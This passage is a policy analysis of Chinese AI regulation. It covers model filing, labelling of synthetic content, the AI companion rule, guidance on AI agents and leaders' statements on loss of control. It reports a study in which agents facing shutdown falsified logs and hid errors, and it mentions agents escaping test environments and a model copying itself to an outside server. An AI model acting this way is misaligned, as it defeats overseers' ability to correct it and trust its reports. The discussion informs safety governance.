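| Date | Services filed, total | Apps registered, total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first two totals for services come from a CAC report that Cui (2025) covered for China Daily. The figures for 2025 are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and subtracting that year's 330 new registrations from the 2025 total gives the 105 apps for 2024. In the first ten months of 2026, the CAC accepted 497 services, more than in all of 2025. There were 48 new services in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for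 generative AI services* (2026). In September and October there were 133, including three that run on phones and one AI companion.

These numbers show that Chinese companies have launched many AI products despite the filing requirement. They don't measure how strict the CAC is, because its notices count only completed filings, not rejected or abandoned ones. The totals also don't reflect how much more cautiously companies may have trained their models because they expected the tests.

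### Enforcement

Regulators mostly enforce the rules through campaigns. The first phase of the "Clear and Bright" campaign, which began in April 2025, led to the removal of more than 3,500 AI products and over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. Regulators also closed or penalised more than 3,700 accounts, according to HSF Kramer. The second phase targeted people who used AI to impersonate others or to spread rumours and pornography.

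The April 2026 campaign targeted the filing system more directly, and regulators also looked for weak security reviews and problems with training data. In the first phase, regulators took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). In June 2026, the CAC also opened a platform where the public can report violations.

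The number of products was about four times the 2025 total. This suggests enforcement increased, but the two campaigns had different targets, and "taking action" against a product may mean less than removing it. The totals also don't show how many of the products lacked a filing, or whether any company paid a fine. Removal from the market is probably a bigger threat to most developers than a fine.

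The amended Cybersecurity Law did not add to these filing duties. Its article on AI is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which describes what the state should do, such as supplying data and computing power. Concordia AI reads the article as a policy signal and notes that it does not directly address specific risks, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. The article may matter more later because it gives regulators a statutory basis for new AI rules.

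### When something goes wrong after launch

TC260's September 2025 guide to emergency response covers what a provider should do when its service causes or suffers an incident. Concordia AI describes three types of incident. Content incidents involve harmful or illegal output, such as an AI system sharing hacking techniques. Data incidents include leaks and poisoned training data. Cyberattacks include tampering with the model and flooding the service with requests until it fails. Zhang and colleagues instead count ten categories, which TC260 took from an older cybersecurity standard.

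The provider then grades the incident on a four-level scale, based on how important the affected service or data is, how much business the company loses and how much harm society suffers. If the Hangzhou chatbot leaked the sensitive personal data of many users, the leak would be a level 2, or "major", incident. Level 1 is for cases such as large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.

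Under the guide, companies should also set up response teams, run drills and monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. In an emergency they may have to suspend the service or retrain the model, and they should report significant incidents to regulators. Afterwards they should review what happened and update their plans.

These procedures would also be useful in a much worse emergency, such as a loss of control over a model, but the guide does not mention that possibility. A company whose model copied itself to an outside server would have to decide for itself how to classify the incident and how serious it was.

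### What the tests look for

The 31 risks in the national standard fall into five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", and nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or health. Five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are badly wrong answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medical advice or industrial control.

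By this count, most of the risks are not political. Even in the first group, only three are plainly political: inciting subversion of the state, harming national security or the national image, and encouraging separatism or social instability. The group also includes promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence, which many Western platforms ban too. But it also covers "false and harmful information" and anything else that Chinese law prohibits, and officials can interpret both broadly enough to cover political speech.

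The tests give extra weight to the first two groups. The company needs at least 50 test questions for each risk in these groups, compared with 20 for each of the others. It also needs at least 200 keywords for each core values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The questions that the model should refuse have to cover only these two groups.

The pass mark for answers applies to the average across all risks. If 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 covered one risk, they would make up 2.5% of the bank, so a model could fail all of them and still reach 90%. The method allows this even for subversion, though a company would be unwise to try it because the CAC can look beyond the average.

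None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability. The closest are promoting terrorism and endangering another person's health. Models must also refuse "obviously extreme" questions, which presumably include a request for a nerve gas recipe. But the company does not have to put such a request in its question bank or find out how much information about nerve gas its model could provide. The standard's cybersecurity provisions, such as the checks for back doors, protect the model from attackers but don't measure how well it could carry out an attack.

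In the 2024 document, TC260 told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The document included no test for these dangers, and the 2025 standard, which companies now use to prepare for filing, leaves the warning out. TC260 may have decided that the subject belonged in its voluntary Framework, to which it was adding catastrophic risks in the same period.

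### Could the same checks cover catastrophic risk?

Zhang and colleagues want China to use the filing system to reduce catastrophic risk. They propose that the CAC accept a frontier model only if its developer has a frontier safety policy and the model has passed tests for dangerous capabilities. In such a policy, a company decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. It might promise to restrict access to any model that could help an amateur make a pathogen.

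The proposal would add to the records and tests that companies already have to provide. Companies keep records on their training data and their plans for monitoring the service, and a safety policy would become one more required document. They also test for the 31 risks, and regulators could add tests such as those the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed for frontier risks. The government would not need a new agency or licence. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) expresses a similar idea in its title.

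The practical case for this is good because companies already follow a CAC procedure, and the numerical pass marks show that Chinese regulators are willing to set precise requirements for models. Zhang and colleagues also cite the 2024 sentence on weapons and self-replication as a precedent, but it is weaker than it looks because TC260 could have turned the sentence into a test in 2025 and instead dropped it.

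Tests for dangerous capabilities would also have to work differently. The current tests measure how often a model gives an unacceptable answer to an ordinary question. For biological weapons, regulators need to know how much a model can help a skilled person who is determined to get around its refusals. A 90% pass mark makes sense for insults but is far too low for pathogens, because a model that passed could still give useful instructions one time in ten. Zhang and colleagues' proposal partly deals with this, since a safety policy ties specific safeguards to specific capabilities. They acknowledge that it would depend on good tests and honest companies, and would work less well against unforeseen dangers.

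A harder problem is that companies have to file only when they offer a service to the Chinese public. An AI system could escape human control or be stolen before then, while the developer is still using it internally. To cover these cases, regulators would have to extend the rules to research and internal use, which they deliberately left out in 2023.

However, the *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) by Human Rights in China, a critic of Chinese censorship, describes political requirements as increasingly part of how AI systems in China are designed and run. The weighting of the tests and the list of topics on which a model must give acceptable answers support this view. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that China's current measures mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophes.

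Alongside its censorship rules, the standard includes user protections that a government interested only in political control would have had little reason to write. Providers must let users opt out, within about four clicks, of having their conversations used for training. If a service is suitable for children, parents must be able to limit how long they use it. CSET noted in its introduction to the 2024 document that other countries also recognise some of the listed risks, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement.

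The filing system is therefore best described as content control with substantial user protection and some cybersecurity. It could become a check on catastrophic risk, but only if regulators made room for very different tests. Given the load of compliance work that Sheehan points out, developers with small safety teams might do tests for dangerous capabilities badly if the CAC just added them to the existing ones. Regulators could avoid this by limiting the new tests to the few companies with frontier models and asking less of the hundreds of ordinary services on the list.

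## Rules for AI-generated content, AI companions and AI agents

Companies test their models for the filing before launch. Since 2025, the CAC and other agencies have also written rules for what happens after launch, when people share synthetic videos, grow attached to chatbots or let AI agents act for them. The binding rules for companies are those on labelling, which took effect on 1 September 2025, and the rule on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Three agencies also issued non-binding opinions on AI agents on 8 May 2026, although some accounts treat these as a regulation.

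### Two kinds of label

The deep synthesis rule of 2023 already required some labels, but providers had no common format for them. Two later documents supplied the details: the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which three other agencies co-signed, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* points out that both implement duties from earlier rules.

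A visible label is one people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture. Services must add one where the public might otherwise be misled. The standard's examples cover most popular uses of generative AI, including chatbots, cloned voices, face swaps, pictures, music and video. For audio, companies can use either a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

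A hidden label is part of the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with a picture, recording or video. It records that AI made the content, which company provided the service and what number the company gave the content. Companies must add this label whether or not the content could mislead anyone.

Companies that generate content add both labels. Platforms where people share content must look for the labels and tell viewers what they find, and users who publish synthetic content must declare it. App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, check its labelling documents. Developers also submit information about their labels when they file an algorithm or go through a security assessment.

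The labelling standard was ready when the measures came out, and both took effect on the same day. This was a change from the 2023 rule on generative AI, after which developers waited several months for TC260 to explain how to test a model, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). The paper quotes the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who saw the labelling rules as a move from principles to "a new stage of refined regulation".

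### One video from generator to platform

When a user asks a video app to generate a ten-second clip of a flooded underground station, the company behind the app must put a notice at an edge or in a corner of the opening frame. The notice must mention AI and say that the video is generated or synthetic. The height of its characters must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side, which is 54 pixels in a vertical phone video 1,080 pixels wide. The notice must stay on screen for at least two seconds, and the company may show it again in the middle or at the end.

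The company also writes a field named "AIGC" into the metadata. The field contains the value 1, which means that AI certainly made the content, along with the company's name or code and the video's number. The company can choose to add a digital signature, which would help reveal later tampering.

If the user downloads the video, the file must include the visible label. The user can ask for a copy without it, and the company may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The company must record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months. The exception covers only the visible label.

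The user then uploads the video to a sharing platform, which has to check the metadata. What it tells viewers depends on how good the evidence is.

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden label that identifies AI content | The video is AI-generated | 1 |
| No hidden label, but the uploader declares AI content | The video may be AI-generated | 2 |
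| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The video is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | Nothing | None |

In the first three cases, the platform also adds its own name and a number to the metadata. An uploader's declaration leads only to a "may be" label, although the uploader is the person most likely to know whether AI generated the content. The CAC presumably reserved the firmest wording for cases with technical evidence.

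The last row is the weak point because the measures set no minimum standard for detecting AI content. A platform with a poor detector therefore has to mark fewer videos.

### How labels get lost

In the example, cutting off the first two seconds also removes the visible label. A screen recording creates a new file without the original metadata, and some programs drop metadata when they convert a video. The platform then has to rely on the uploader's honesty or its own detector. A watermark in the picture would survive some of these changes. The CAC encourages watermarks, but the standard permits them without requiring them.

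The measures forbid people to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels, or to offer tools for doing so. The ban on forgery matters because someone could put an AI label on a genuine video to discredit it. The measures set no fines, so regulators have to punish violations under other laws and rules.

There is little public evidence on how many companies comply. Missing labels were among the targets of the April 2026 campaign, but the CAC's national totals do not separate them from other violations. Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026) reports that Beijing's cyberspace office has "fully implemented" both kinds of label, and that during the 2026 campaign it acted against 2,337 accounts and 57 apps and removed 92,800 pieces of content. Fifty-seven apps is not many for a city with 259 filed models, about a fifth of the national list. These numbers cover all kinds of violations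 and do not show what share of synthetic videos carries a label. Measuring that share would require sampling AI videos on the large platforms and checking them for both labels.

The labels mainly protect users from deception. They also help with content control, because investigators can use the company's code and the video's number to trace it to the service that made it, and the CAC wants companies to share label information to help fight crime. Services that generate content already had a duty to label it before 2025. The articles that apply to them refer back to the deep synthesis rule, and the standard only set the format. The measures added a duty for platforms to check uploads for hidden labels and mark suspected AI content. The article on platforms refers to no earlier duty of this kind.

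### Companions: the draft and the final rule

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a friend, partner or relative and keeps up an emotional relationship with the user. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* cites industry estimates that Chinese companies earned about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) from such products in 2025. It also cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which about a fifth preferred to chat only with AI rather than talk with real people.

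The Chinese government had long restricted video games for minors but had hardly applied this approach to AI. Singer and Sheehan describe the 2023 rule's passage on AI addiction as a vague call that gave no details and was not later enforced. They add that Chinese policy discussions often mention a US lawsuit that a mother brought against Character.ai after her teenage son's suicide.

The CAC published a draft rule on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final rule on 10 April 2026. Both versions have 32 articles, but many of the duties changed.

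| Subject | Draft | Final rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that simulates human traits and interacts emotionally | Only continuous emotional interaction; other work, study and customer service tools are exempt | Softer |
| Start of safety duties | Design | Deployment | Softer |
| Training data | Must fit core socialist values and reflect traditional culture; sources traceable | Must fit core socialist values; sources lawful | Softer |
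| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent needed | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information | Softer |
| User threatens suicide | A person takes over the chat; company alerts a guardian or emergency contact | Company intervenes, for example by offering help, and alerts the contact | Softer |
| Older users | No simulated relatives | Guidance and risk warnings | Softer |
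| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours | Mixed |
| Serious safety risk | Restrict service, keep records, tell the authorities | Restrict service, keep records | Softer |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Guardian's consent needed | Banned | Stricter |
| Other companions for minors | Guardian's consent needed for emotional companionship | Consent needed only under 14 | Softer for ages 14 to 17 |
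| Content for minors | No separate ban | Ban on content that may encourage unsafe acts, extreme moods or bad habits | Stricter |
| Pleasing users too much | No explicit ban | Banned if it causes dependence and harms real relationships | Stricter |
| Fines | None in the rule itself | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan | Stricter |

The narrower scope probably helps companies most. Almost any chatbot can simulate human traits and respond to emotions, so the draft could have covered general assistants used by hundreds of millions of people. The final rule exempts these assistants unless they offer continuous emotional interaction.

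The change on training data also benefited developers, who use conversations to improve their models. The existing national standard lets them do this unless the user opts out. The draft would have required users of human-like services to opt in, and Singer and Sheehan predicted in February that the CAC would soften or drop this requirement. Under the final rule, a company needs separate consent only if the conversation contains sensitive personal information. That category could still cover much of what people tell a companion, such as details of an illness.

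Dropping the human takeover requirement spared large services from having to keep trained staff available around the clock, but there was also a safety argument for it. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger suddenly joining a private conversation could make a crisis worse. The duty to intervene also became broader, because companies now have to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user faces a serious financial loss, as well as when the user's life is in danger. They must ask every user for the necessary details, including age and a contact, while the draft required contacts at registration only from minors and older people.

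Concordia AI found that the final version softened the rule overall but tightened child protection. This is broadly right, but the effect depends on the child's age. The draft would have let companies offer a 16-year-old a virtual girlfriend with a parent's permission. The final version bans this even with permission. The draft also required permission for emotional companionship, but the final version lets a 16-year-old use human-like services without it if they don't simulate an intimate relationship. Companies must also offer a mode for minors with time limits and reminders of real life, which guardians can use to receive risk alerts, block particular characters and limit spending.

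The CAC also made two smaller changes to the draft. It dropped a reference to preventing "misuse and loss of control" (滥用失控) and lengthened the list of forbidden political content. The list now includes subversion and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that challenge its own. Companies already had to avoid such content under the 2023 rule, so the longer list probably changes little in practice. But it shows that the CAC still writes content control into rules that mainly protect users.

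Providers must assess a service's safety when they launch it, add relevant functions or make major changes, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They send the report to the provincial cyberspace office, and app stores must check that the provider has completed the assessments and filings. The assessment covers how the provider recognises users in crisis and protects minors, and how long people use the service. Just Security notes that emotional dependence, the main target of the rule, has no category of its own in the assessment.

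The fines are small for a large technology company. The maximum, 200,000 yuan (about $29,600), applies only when a violation harms someone's life or health. As with filing, companies have more to fear from an order to stop the service.

### What the platforms did in July 2026

The largest companies reacted before the rule took effect. Tencent closed the custom characters on its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, which had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, announced in early July that they would do the same on 15 July. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reported that Doubao's users could export their conversations and that ByteDance planned to delete the data on 15 October. According to Just Security, some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives, while some parents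 were relieved.

The rule did not require these closures, since companies may still offer companions to adults. It dropped even the draft's ban on simulating an older user's relatives. The companies may have judged that removing the characters was safer than guessing what regulators would count as continuous emotional interaction. They may also have had commercial reasons. Doubao cited a "product adjustment", and the industry observer Liu Dingding told Ma and Zhang that the companies might also want to spend less on features that earn little.

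The companionship business continued after the features were closed. ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Under Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July, the app "may" require age verification, but it was mostly up to users or guardians to turn on the mode for minors. That mode left only four characters, all teachers or tutors, according to a Beijing Daily investigation cited by Just Security. The protection was strict for children identified as minors, but a child could register with an adult's phone or identity number. People's Daily's commentary *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* had already complained in the spring that such modes were often a formality. Smaller companion apps also kept running after the deadline, and users may move to them.

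The central definition remains unclear. A study assistant can become a friend without any change to the product. Hong Yanqing, who helps to draft standards at TC260, has proposed a test with three criteria:

- The AI is actively recognising the user's emotions.
- The results affect its answers.
- It replies in a structured, empathetic style.

A conversation that meets two of these criteria would count as emotional interaction. TC260 has asked for contributions to a standard for the rule, and such a test could make the rule's limits clearer. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) also criticise the definitions, and want the law to define vulnerable users partly by their mental state. Their objection is sensible, because a depressed 30-year-old may need more protection than a healthy 70-year-old.

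Of the three documents, the companion rule adds the most to the duties companies already had in 2024. It turns a vague duty to prevent addiction among minors into specific limits, reminders and interventions, some of which also protect adults. The rule mainly aims to protect users. American states have moved in a similar direction (Just Security; Singer and Sheehan), though California relies more on lawsuits and China more on assessments by companies and checks by regulators.

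### Why the agent opinions are not a regulation

Doubao and Qwen called their custom characters "agents" (智能体), the word Chinese officials use for AI systems that carry out tasks. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reported the closures under a headline about "disabling AI agents". China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), drawing on Caixin, explains that the companies removed role-playing chatbots, not agents that shop or book travel. The shared name may be why some English-language sources say that the opinions on agents became enforceable on 15 July 2026, which is actually the date of the companion rule.

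The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued the agent document as *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* (智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见). An "implementation opinion" tells officials and industry how to carry out a policy, in this case the State Council's AI+ policy, according to the original preamble reproduced in Sinocism's bilingual edition. The companion rule is a numbered order based on the Cybersecurity Law and other legislation, and it sets an effective date and fines. The agent document's provisions on security and governance include no date or penalty. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document "implementation guidelines". Legal 500 describes it as a policy document and finds that China has no dedicated binding rules for agents.

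Older rules still apply to some of what agents do. For example, the 2023 rule on generative AI covers agents that write text for the public. But the older rules were not written for systems that can spend money or delete files, and they leave open who is responsible when an agent does either by mistake.

### Who decides, the user or the agent

The agencies want to divide an agent's decisions into three levels, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Some decisions belong only to the user, some need the user's authorisation, and the agent can make the rest by itself. For example, an agent that plans business trips might compare trains by itself, ask permission before buying a ticket, and let the traveller decide whether to share a passport number. The opinions don't assign particular actions to the levels. Whether an agent may make payments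 or approve loans by itself is a question for later standards or for regulators in each sector.

Users should also know what an agent decides on its own and keep the final say over those decisions. This works well when a user can cancel the action, such as a hotel booking, but helps much less once an agent has sent a confidential email.

Users also need honest information to exercise the final say, and they lack it when an agent falsifies its logs. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, researchers from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks that they could complete only through harmful actions. Eight models misbehaved in more than 65% of cases, according to Concordia AI's summary. When agents faced a possible shutdown, they falsified logs and hid errors. These were constructed dilemmas, so the rates are weak evidence of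 how often this happens in daily use.

The opinions also call for better ways to detect improper behaviour, intervene in it, block it and recover from it. This passage appears among the plans for technical research, next to tools for developing and testing agents, and sets no deadline or minimum performance. It is weaker than a Reuters report in The Straits Times suggested, which said the guidelines "require" developers to improve these abilities. Another passage calls for people and machines to review and block risky actions together, again without saying which companies must do so.

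Chinese researchers are already working on such tools. *AIR*, a system from Tianjin University, detects an incident while the agent is running, guides the agent through containment and recovery, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. Concordia AI reports that AIR had success rates above 90% in tests on agents that write code, operate computers or control robots. These results suggest that regulators could ask for recovery measures, though known kinds of incident in a test are easier to handle than an unexpected failure in a hospital or a bank.

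The agencies mention "loss of operational control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and software flaws, but Geopolitechs observes that the document does not centre on catastrophic risk. It reports that many Chinese experts think warnings about runaway agents depend on the agents having unlimited resources and permissions, which people can restrict with spending limits, computing quotas and off switches. Such limits would stop many failures, but the incidents listed in version 3.0 of the Framework suggest that the limits need testing.

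### From opinions to duties

The government also wants agents to spread quickly through the economy. The State Council aims for new smart devices and agents to reach more than 90% of their potential users by 2030. Xinhua's *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (2026) cites a survey in which the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. Its account of the opinions highlights the 19 uses that the agencies want to promote, and mentions leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and uncontrolled behaviour as obstacles to wider adoption.

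The opinions outline a stricter future system. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and other regulators would decide where companies may use agents, and could demand filing, testing and product recalls under the relevant laws. For entertainment and office work, companies would mostly assess themselves. For example, a hospital's diagnostic agent could face a check before use, unlike an agent that sorts email. Beijing's city government plans to explore such a graded system, but through its ten measures of October 2026 it also offers the industry support, including up to 30 million yuan for eligible projects.

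China has made more progress on standards for connecting agents than on standards for checking them. In June 2026, the standards authorities published seven national documents on how agents identify themselves, find each other, communicate and use tools. More than 70 companies, universities and institutes took part, according to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新* (2026). Standards for auditing agents and for their transactions, which would help a user find out what an agent did and who should pay for a mistake, were still to come. TC260's report on agents proposes eight more standards, six of them for the next one or two years. Concordia AI expects a general security framework to come first.

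A more immediate control came on 6 November 2026, when MIIT issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with pre-installed agents. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) summarises the notice, which covers agents' permissions, data security and execution of tasks. It calls for risk assessments and improved testing before devices may connect to the network. If a manufacturer wants to add an agent through an online update, experts must first assess the plan. App developers should also be able to declare whether they allow an agent to operate their app. Because phones need official approval to use China's networks, MIIT can enforce such requirements more easily than those in the May opinions can be enforced.

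Some developers also have a binding duty to obtain ethics review. Under rules that MIIT and nine other bodies published in April 2026, companies, universities and research institutes need ethics committees to review AI projects before they go ahead. Highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger safety or health also need review by outside experts, according to Legal 500. Unlike the filing system, these rules cover research, so an agent for a chemical plant could need review before it is sold. How strict the review will be depends on supporting standards that two government-linked institutes have announced but not yet issued.

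The May opinions did not themselves add to the binding duties companies had in 2024. They mainly serve to protect users and strengthen cybersecurity, by limiting what an agent may do without permission and calling for defences against attacks on it. Their provisions on human control could also help reduce catastrophic risks, but only once regulators decide which actions an agent must never take on its own and test whether it complies.

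## What China's leaders say and plan about frontier risk

Chinese regulators are unlikely to impose strict rules on human control of AI unless the Party leadership wants them. Since 2024, senior leaders have spoken about AI risk more often and more specifically, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping publicly warned about losing control of AI. But their written plans mention few risks beyond deepfakes and the misuse of data. Beijing has also rejected American calls to slow AI development.

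### Statements from 2024 to 2026

The audience matters here, because a leader who only wants to impress foreigners has little reason to repeat the message to Chinese officials.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Main audience | Message on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Party Central Committee, third plenum | Chinese officials | Links AI safety with national security |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, executive vice premier, World Economic Forum in Davos | Foreign leaders and executives | Unchecked AI competition is a "gray rhino" |
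| February 2025 | Xi Jinping, Politburo study session on public security | Chinese officials | AI belongs among the dangers that need "preemptive prevention" |
| April 2025 | Xi, Politburo study session on AI | Chinese officials | Calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| January 2026 | Xi, Politburo study session on future technologies | Chinese officials | Warns of loss of control over new technologies in general |
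| July 2026 | Xi, World AI Conference in Shanghai | China and abroad | Mentions "loss of control" of AI, and "inherent and secondary risks" |
| September 2026 | Xi, White House | Mainly the United States | AI development should be "always under human control" |

In a December 2024 essay, a researcher at a think tank close to the national security authorities concluded from the plenum's resolution that AI safety would be a "key area of work for the next five years", according to Concordia AI. The essay covers the use of AI for biological and nuclear weapons but does not explicitly address loss of control over AI. It also treats developing AI more slowly than other countries as a security risk.

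Ding is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, and heads the Party's science and technology commission. A "gray rhino" is a very likely but neglected danger. Officials have rarely applied the term to a specific risk, and when they applied it to finance, government action tended to follow. Ding also said that China "will not engage in reckless international competition" and compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence.

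Five weeks later, the government added AI safety to the risks that officials must monitor under the National Emergency Response Plan, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. At the February study session, Xi grouped AI with food safety, industrial accidents and natural disasters. Chinese officials have long experience responding to such dangers with inspections, warnings and drills. These methods suit an AI-enabled fraud wave or a failing power grid better than a model that becomes dangerous before anyone outside the laboratory knows.

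The speech in Shanghai was Xi's first at the World AI Conference and, as far as outside specialists know, the first in which he spoke of loss of control over AI specifically. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted by Stanford, that outsiders had previously seen only summaries of his main remarks on AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group noted that Xi placed the risks prominently. Leaders used to mention safety near the end of a speech, often in a brief list with other governance topics.

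Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks (内生和衍生风险) closely resembles the one TC260's Framework makes between inherent and derivative risks. His speechwriters may have drawn on the regulators' technical work, although the terms are general enough that the resemblance could be a coincidence.

### What "control" means

Like the Chinese term for "loss of control", the word "controllable" has several meanings. Arcesati notes that Chinese policymakers have used it to refer to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. The day before Xi's speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal suggested a wider meaning, in which people keep their judgement and power in a world full of AI. Arcesati finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend.

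Lee asks whose control Xi has in mind. Her best evidence for a political reading is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, in a magazine affiliated with the CAC. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned of hostile forces waging "public-opinion warfare" with synthetic video, and said a convincing fake about a senior leader could trigger unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology. Chen runs an intelligence service, so his priorities probably differ from those of the science ministry, but Chen's ministry has far more authority than China's frontier-risk researchers.

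Foreign visitors to the conference disagreed about how much had changed. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), published by the Asia Society, Alvin Wang Graylin reports that contacts close to the regulators still understood safety as security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from the priorities of Chinese laboratories, which treated safety as compliance. In the same collection, Paul Triolo calls Xi's remarks groundbreaking and quotes a leading AI safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me".

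The two accounts are compatible. Graylin describes what regulators and companies were doing in July 2026, while Triolo describes a speech and the growing number of institutions that study safety. Chinese officials take cues from the top leader, but they need time to turn a speech into rules, and they may never do so. Graylin also predicted that proposals about loss of control would win little support from Beijing, and that cooperation against criminals who misuse AI had better prospects. The first prediction now looks somewhat too pessimistic, because human oversight of advanced models was on the agenda of the China-US talks by November.

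The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank under MIIT, has explained in unusual detail why loss of control should not be the top priority. In November 2025 it published a 58-page report on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. It rated data leaks from chatbots a medium priority, since they are likely but not very severe. It rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, "medium-low". CAICT considered this risk extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

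CAICT's method lowers a risk's priority if harm is unlikely, and lowers it again if the technology is immature. This counts nearly the same consideration twice, because an immature technology is also less likely to cause harm soon. A possible catastrophe therefore ranks below a nuisance until the technology exists, when there may be little time left to prepare. The ranking also predates the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents got out of test environments. If CAICT applied the same method again, it would have good reason to raise its ratings for likelihood and maturity, which would raise the priority.

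### What the Five-Year Plan commits to

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature released in March 2026, sets priorities for 2026 to 2030. It guides budgets and ministries' agendas but creates no direct duties for companies. The previous plan mentioned AI safety technology only briefly. The new one covers safety in several sections, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

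Officials are to strengthen the existing system of algorithm registration and security assessments, and to improve laws and ethics guidelines. They should also manage risks throughout an AI system's life, through safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This wording closely follows Xi's remarks at the April 2025 study session. The only specific dangers in these passages are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". Concordia AI considers general wording sensible in a document that has to last five years. However, the drafters did include those three examples, and they could have added a biological or cyber risk.

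Employment receives much more attention. The government wants to monitor AI's effect on the labour market, retrain workers and help those who lose their jobs. The plan also cautiously calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". Its main focus remains the use of AI throughout the economy. The head of the NDRC cited a projection that AI-related industries will produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030.

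The NDRC's planning report for 2026 is slightly more specific about safety than the agency was in 2025, when it wrote of integrating safety and ethics into AI research and applications. The new report promises to advance AI legislation and speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. The premier's annual work report also called for better AI governance for the first time. None of this adds a requirement for frontier models, but it gives ministries a reason to propose one.

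The government named a more serious danger in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, which called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and military uses) "increasingly prominent". It did not extend the warning to AI-enabled biological or cyber attacks. Concordia AI suspects that the focus on chemicals reflects a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted with the international body that oversees the chemical weapons ban.

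### A general AI law, announced and postponed

After the government put off the general AI law announced in 2023, the legislature's plans for it became vaguer. In March 2025, its Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. In 2026 it repeated the promise in almost the same words, though it now gave AI its own sentence instead of listing it among new technologies. The justice minister, He Rong, went a little further that month and pledged to speed up research and legislation.

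Two groups of legal scholars had written their own model AI laws by the end of 2025, and in October 2026 Caixin reported on a further proposal from Zhejiang University. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the two groups, wants a law that covers AI from design to retirement. He argues that the existing rules are fragmented and weakly implemented, and that AI is too dangerous for China to develop first and regulate later.

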